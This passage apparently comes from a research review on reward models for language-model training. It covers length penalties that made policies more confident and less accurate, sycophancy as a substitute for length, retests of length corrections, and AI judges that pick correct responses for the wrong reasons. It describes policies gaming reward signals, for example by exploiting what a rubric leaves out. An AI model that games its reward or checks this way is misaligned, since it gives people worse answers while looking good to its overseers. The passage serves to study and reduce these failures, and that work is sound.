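| 0 | 204 tokens | 80% | 56% | 61% |
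| 4 | 188 tokens | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 tokens | 84% | 41% | 62% |

With the larger penalty, the policy became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence predicted less well whether it was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. It is less certain that a reward for confidence led to it. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and the researchers didn't test directly whether the policy had come to rely more on confidence for its score. The penalty was also large, since a lead of 8 points makes a choice almost certain under the Bradley-Terry model. The estimate of 41% is rough, with a margin of error from 29% to 52%.

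Another possible substitute for length is agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who described a conflict in which other Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour agreement. But the trained policies above showed no clear change in sycophancy.

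The researchers also retested two published corrections for length, using five reward models to choose the best of 64 responses. One correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve that predicts the score from length and subtracts the predicted score. Across all responses to all prompts, this cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But the best response is chosen from answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. One model's correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23. On school mathematics, another model's choices became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

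The other correction, the edit to hidden states, brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models on general requests and improved the chosen responses for four of them. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so they have a stake in one of the methods they compared.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them. The papers on another twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features to show what else had changed. The researchers recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy before and after. Even then, a developer can rule out substitution only among the features measured.

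### Replacing overall preference with explicit criteria

A developer might avoid some of these problems by having raters, or an AI judge, check responses against a list of criteria instead of asking which response is better overall. Any taste not on the list would then have less chance to affect the result.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such lists from the reasons that expert raters wrote for their choices. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points, keeping those backed by specific evidence and dropping general impressions. They then asked AI judges to give reasons for their choices and counted how many of the human raters' points the judges had also found.

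In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100. The raters preferred the response that named the product and kept each advertisement under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same response but gave none of the raters' four reasons, and praised the emojis. The larger o3 gave three of the four. Even the best AI judges gave only about 40% of the raters' reasons on average, so they may have made many of their correct choices for other reasons.

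The researchers next trained a generative reward model to give reasons like the human ones. When it picked the right response, it earned a reward in proportion to how well its reasons matched those of the raters, and when it picked the wrong one, it earned nothing. It was more accurate than a model trained on choices alone, by 3 percentage points on RM-Bench and 7 on another benchmark, JudgeBench. It also recovered 37% of the human reasons, compared with 25% for the other model. Policies trained against it did better at creative writing too. The method needs written reasons from raters, which cost more to collect than choices, though asking for reasons may also make raters more careful.

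Criteria also introduce arbitrary preferences. In the advertising example, one of the four human reasons was that hashtags are inappropriate in an advertisement. Many advertisers would disagree, yet this reason counted as much as leaving out the product's name. A program could check the limit of 100 perfectly, but someone first had to decide that the user meant characters, not words.

The procedure also tends to remove tastes that are hard to justify or that people don't share. Dropping general impressions makes sense for factual answers, but a reader may like a poem without being able to point to evidence. For their creative writing test, the researchers removed the examples on which raters disagreed, leaving 207 of 350. Raters can also be wrong about what influenced their choices, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu's analysis of PRISM suggests.

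A policy can still exploit whatever a rubric's criteria leave out. If every criterion concerns content, for instance, the policy may learn to write in a style that makes the judge more likely to mark the criteria as met. Lamparth and colleagues state their results for any single score, including one produced by a rubric or an automatic check.

### Deciding which preferences are unwanted

Ratings don't show which preferences are unwanted, so researchers have to decide. Movva and colleagues decided that votes against refusals were mistakes, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet relied on a benchmark whose designers had already decided that style should not count. Fein and colleagues decided that a hedged correct answer should always score above a confident wrong one. These decisions are sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that collecting more ratings of the same kind could not have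 replaced them.

Many preferences are clearly unwanted. Developers don't need a theory of human values to see that three spaces between words do not improve an answer, or that a reward model shouldn't favour invented quotations. They can remove such preferences as soon as they know about them, so the main difficulty is finding them.

Jokes, lists and warmth are harder, because some people want them and others do not. A developer could show people pairs of answers that differ in only one of these features, then adjust the reward model until it favours the feature as strongly as they do. This would have stopped Bharadwaj and colleagues from pushing the preference for lists too low. But the reward model would also match people's bad preferences. A developer who matched it to Arena's voters would have kept their preference for unsafe answers.
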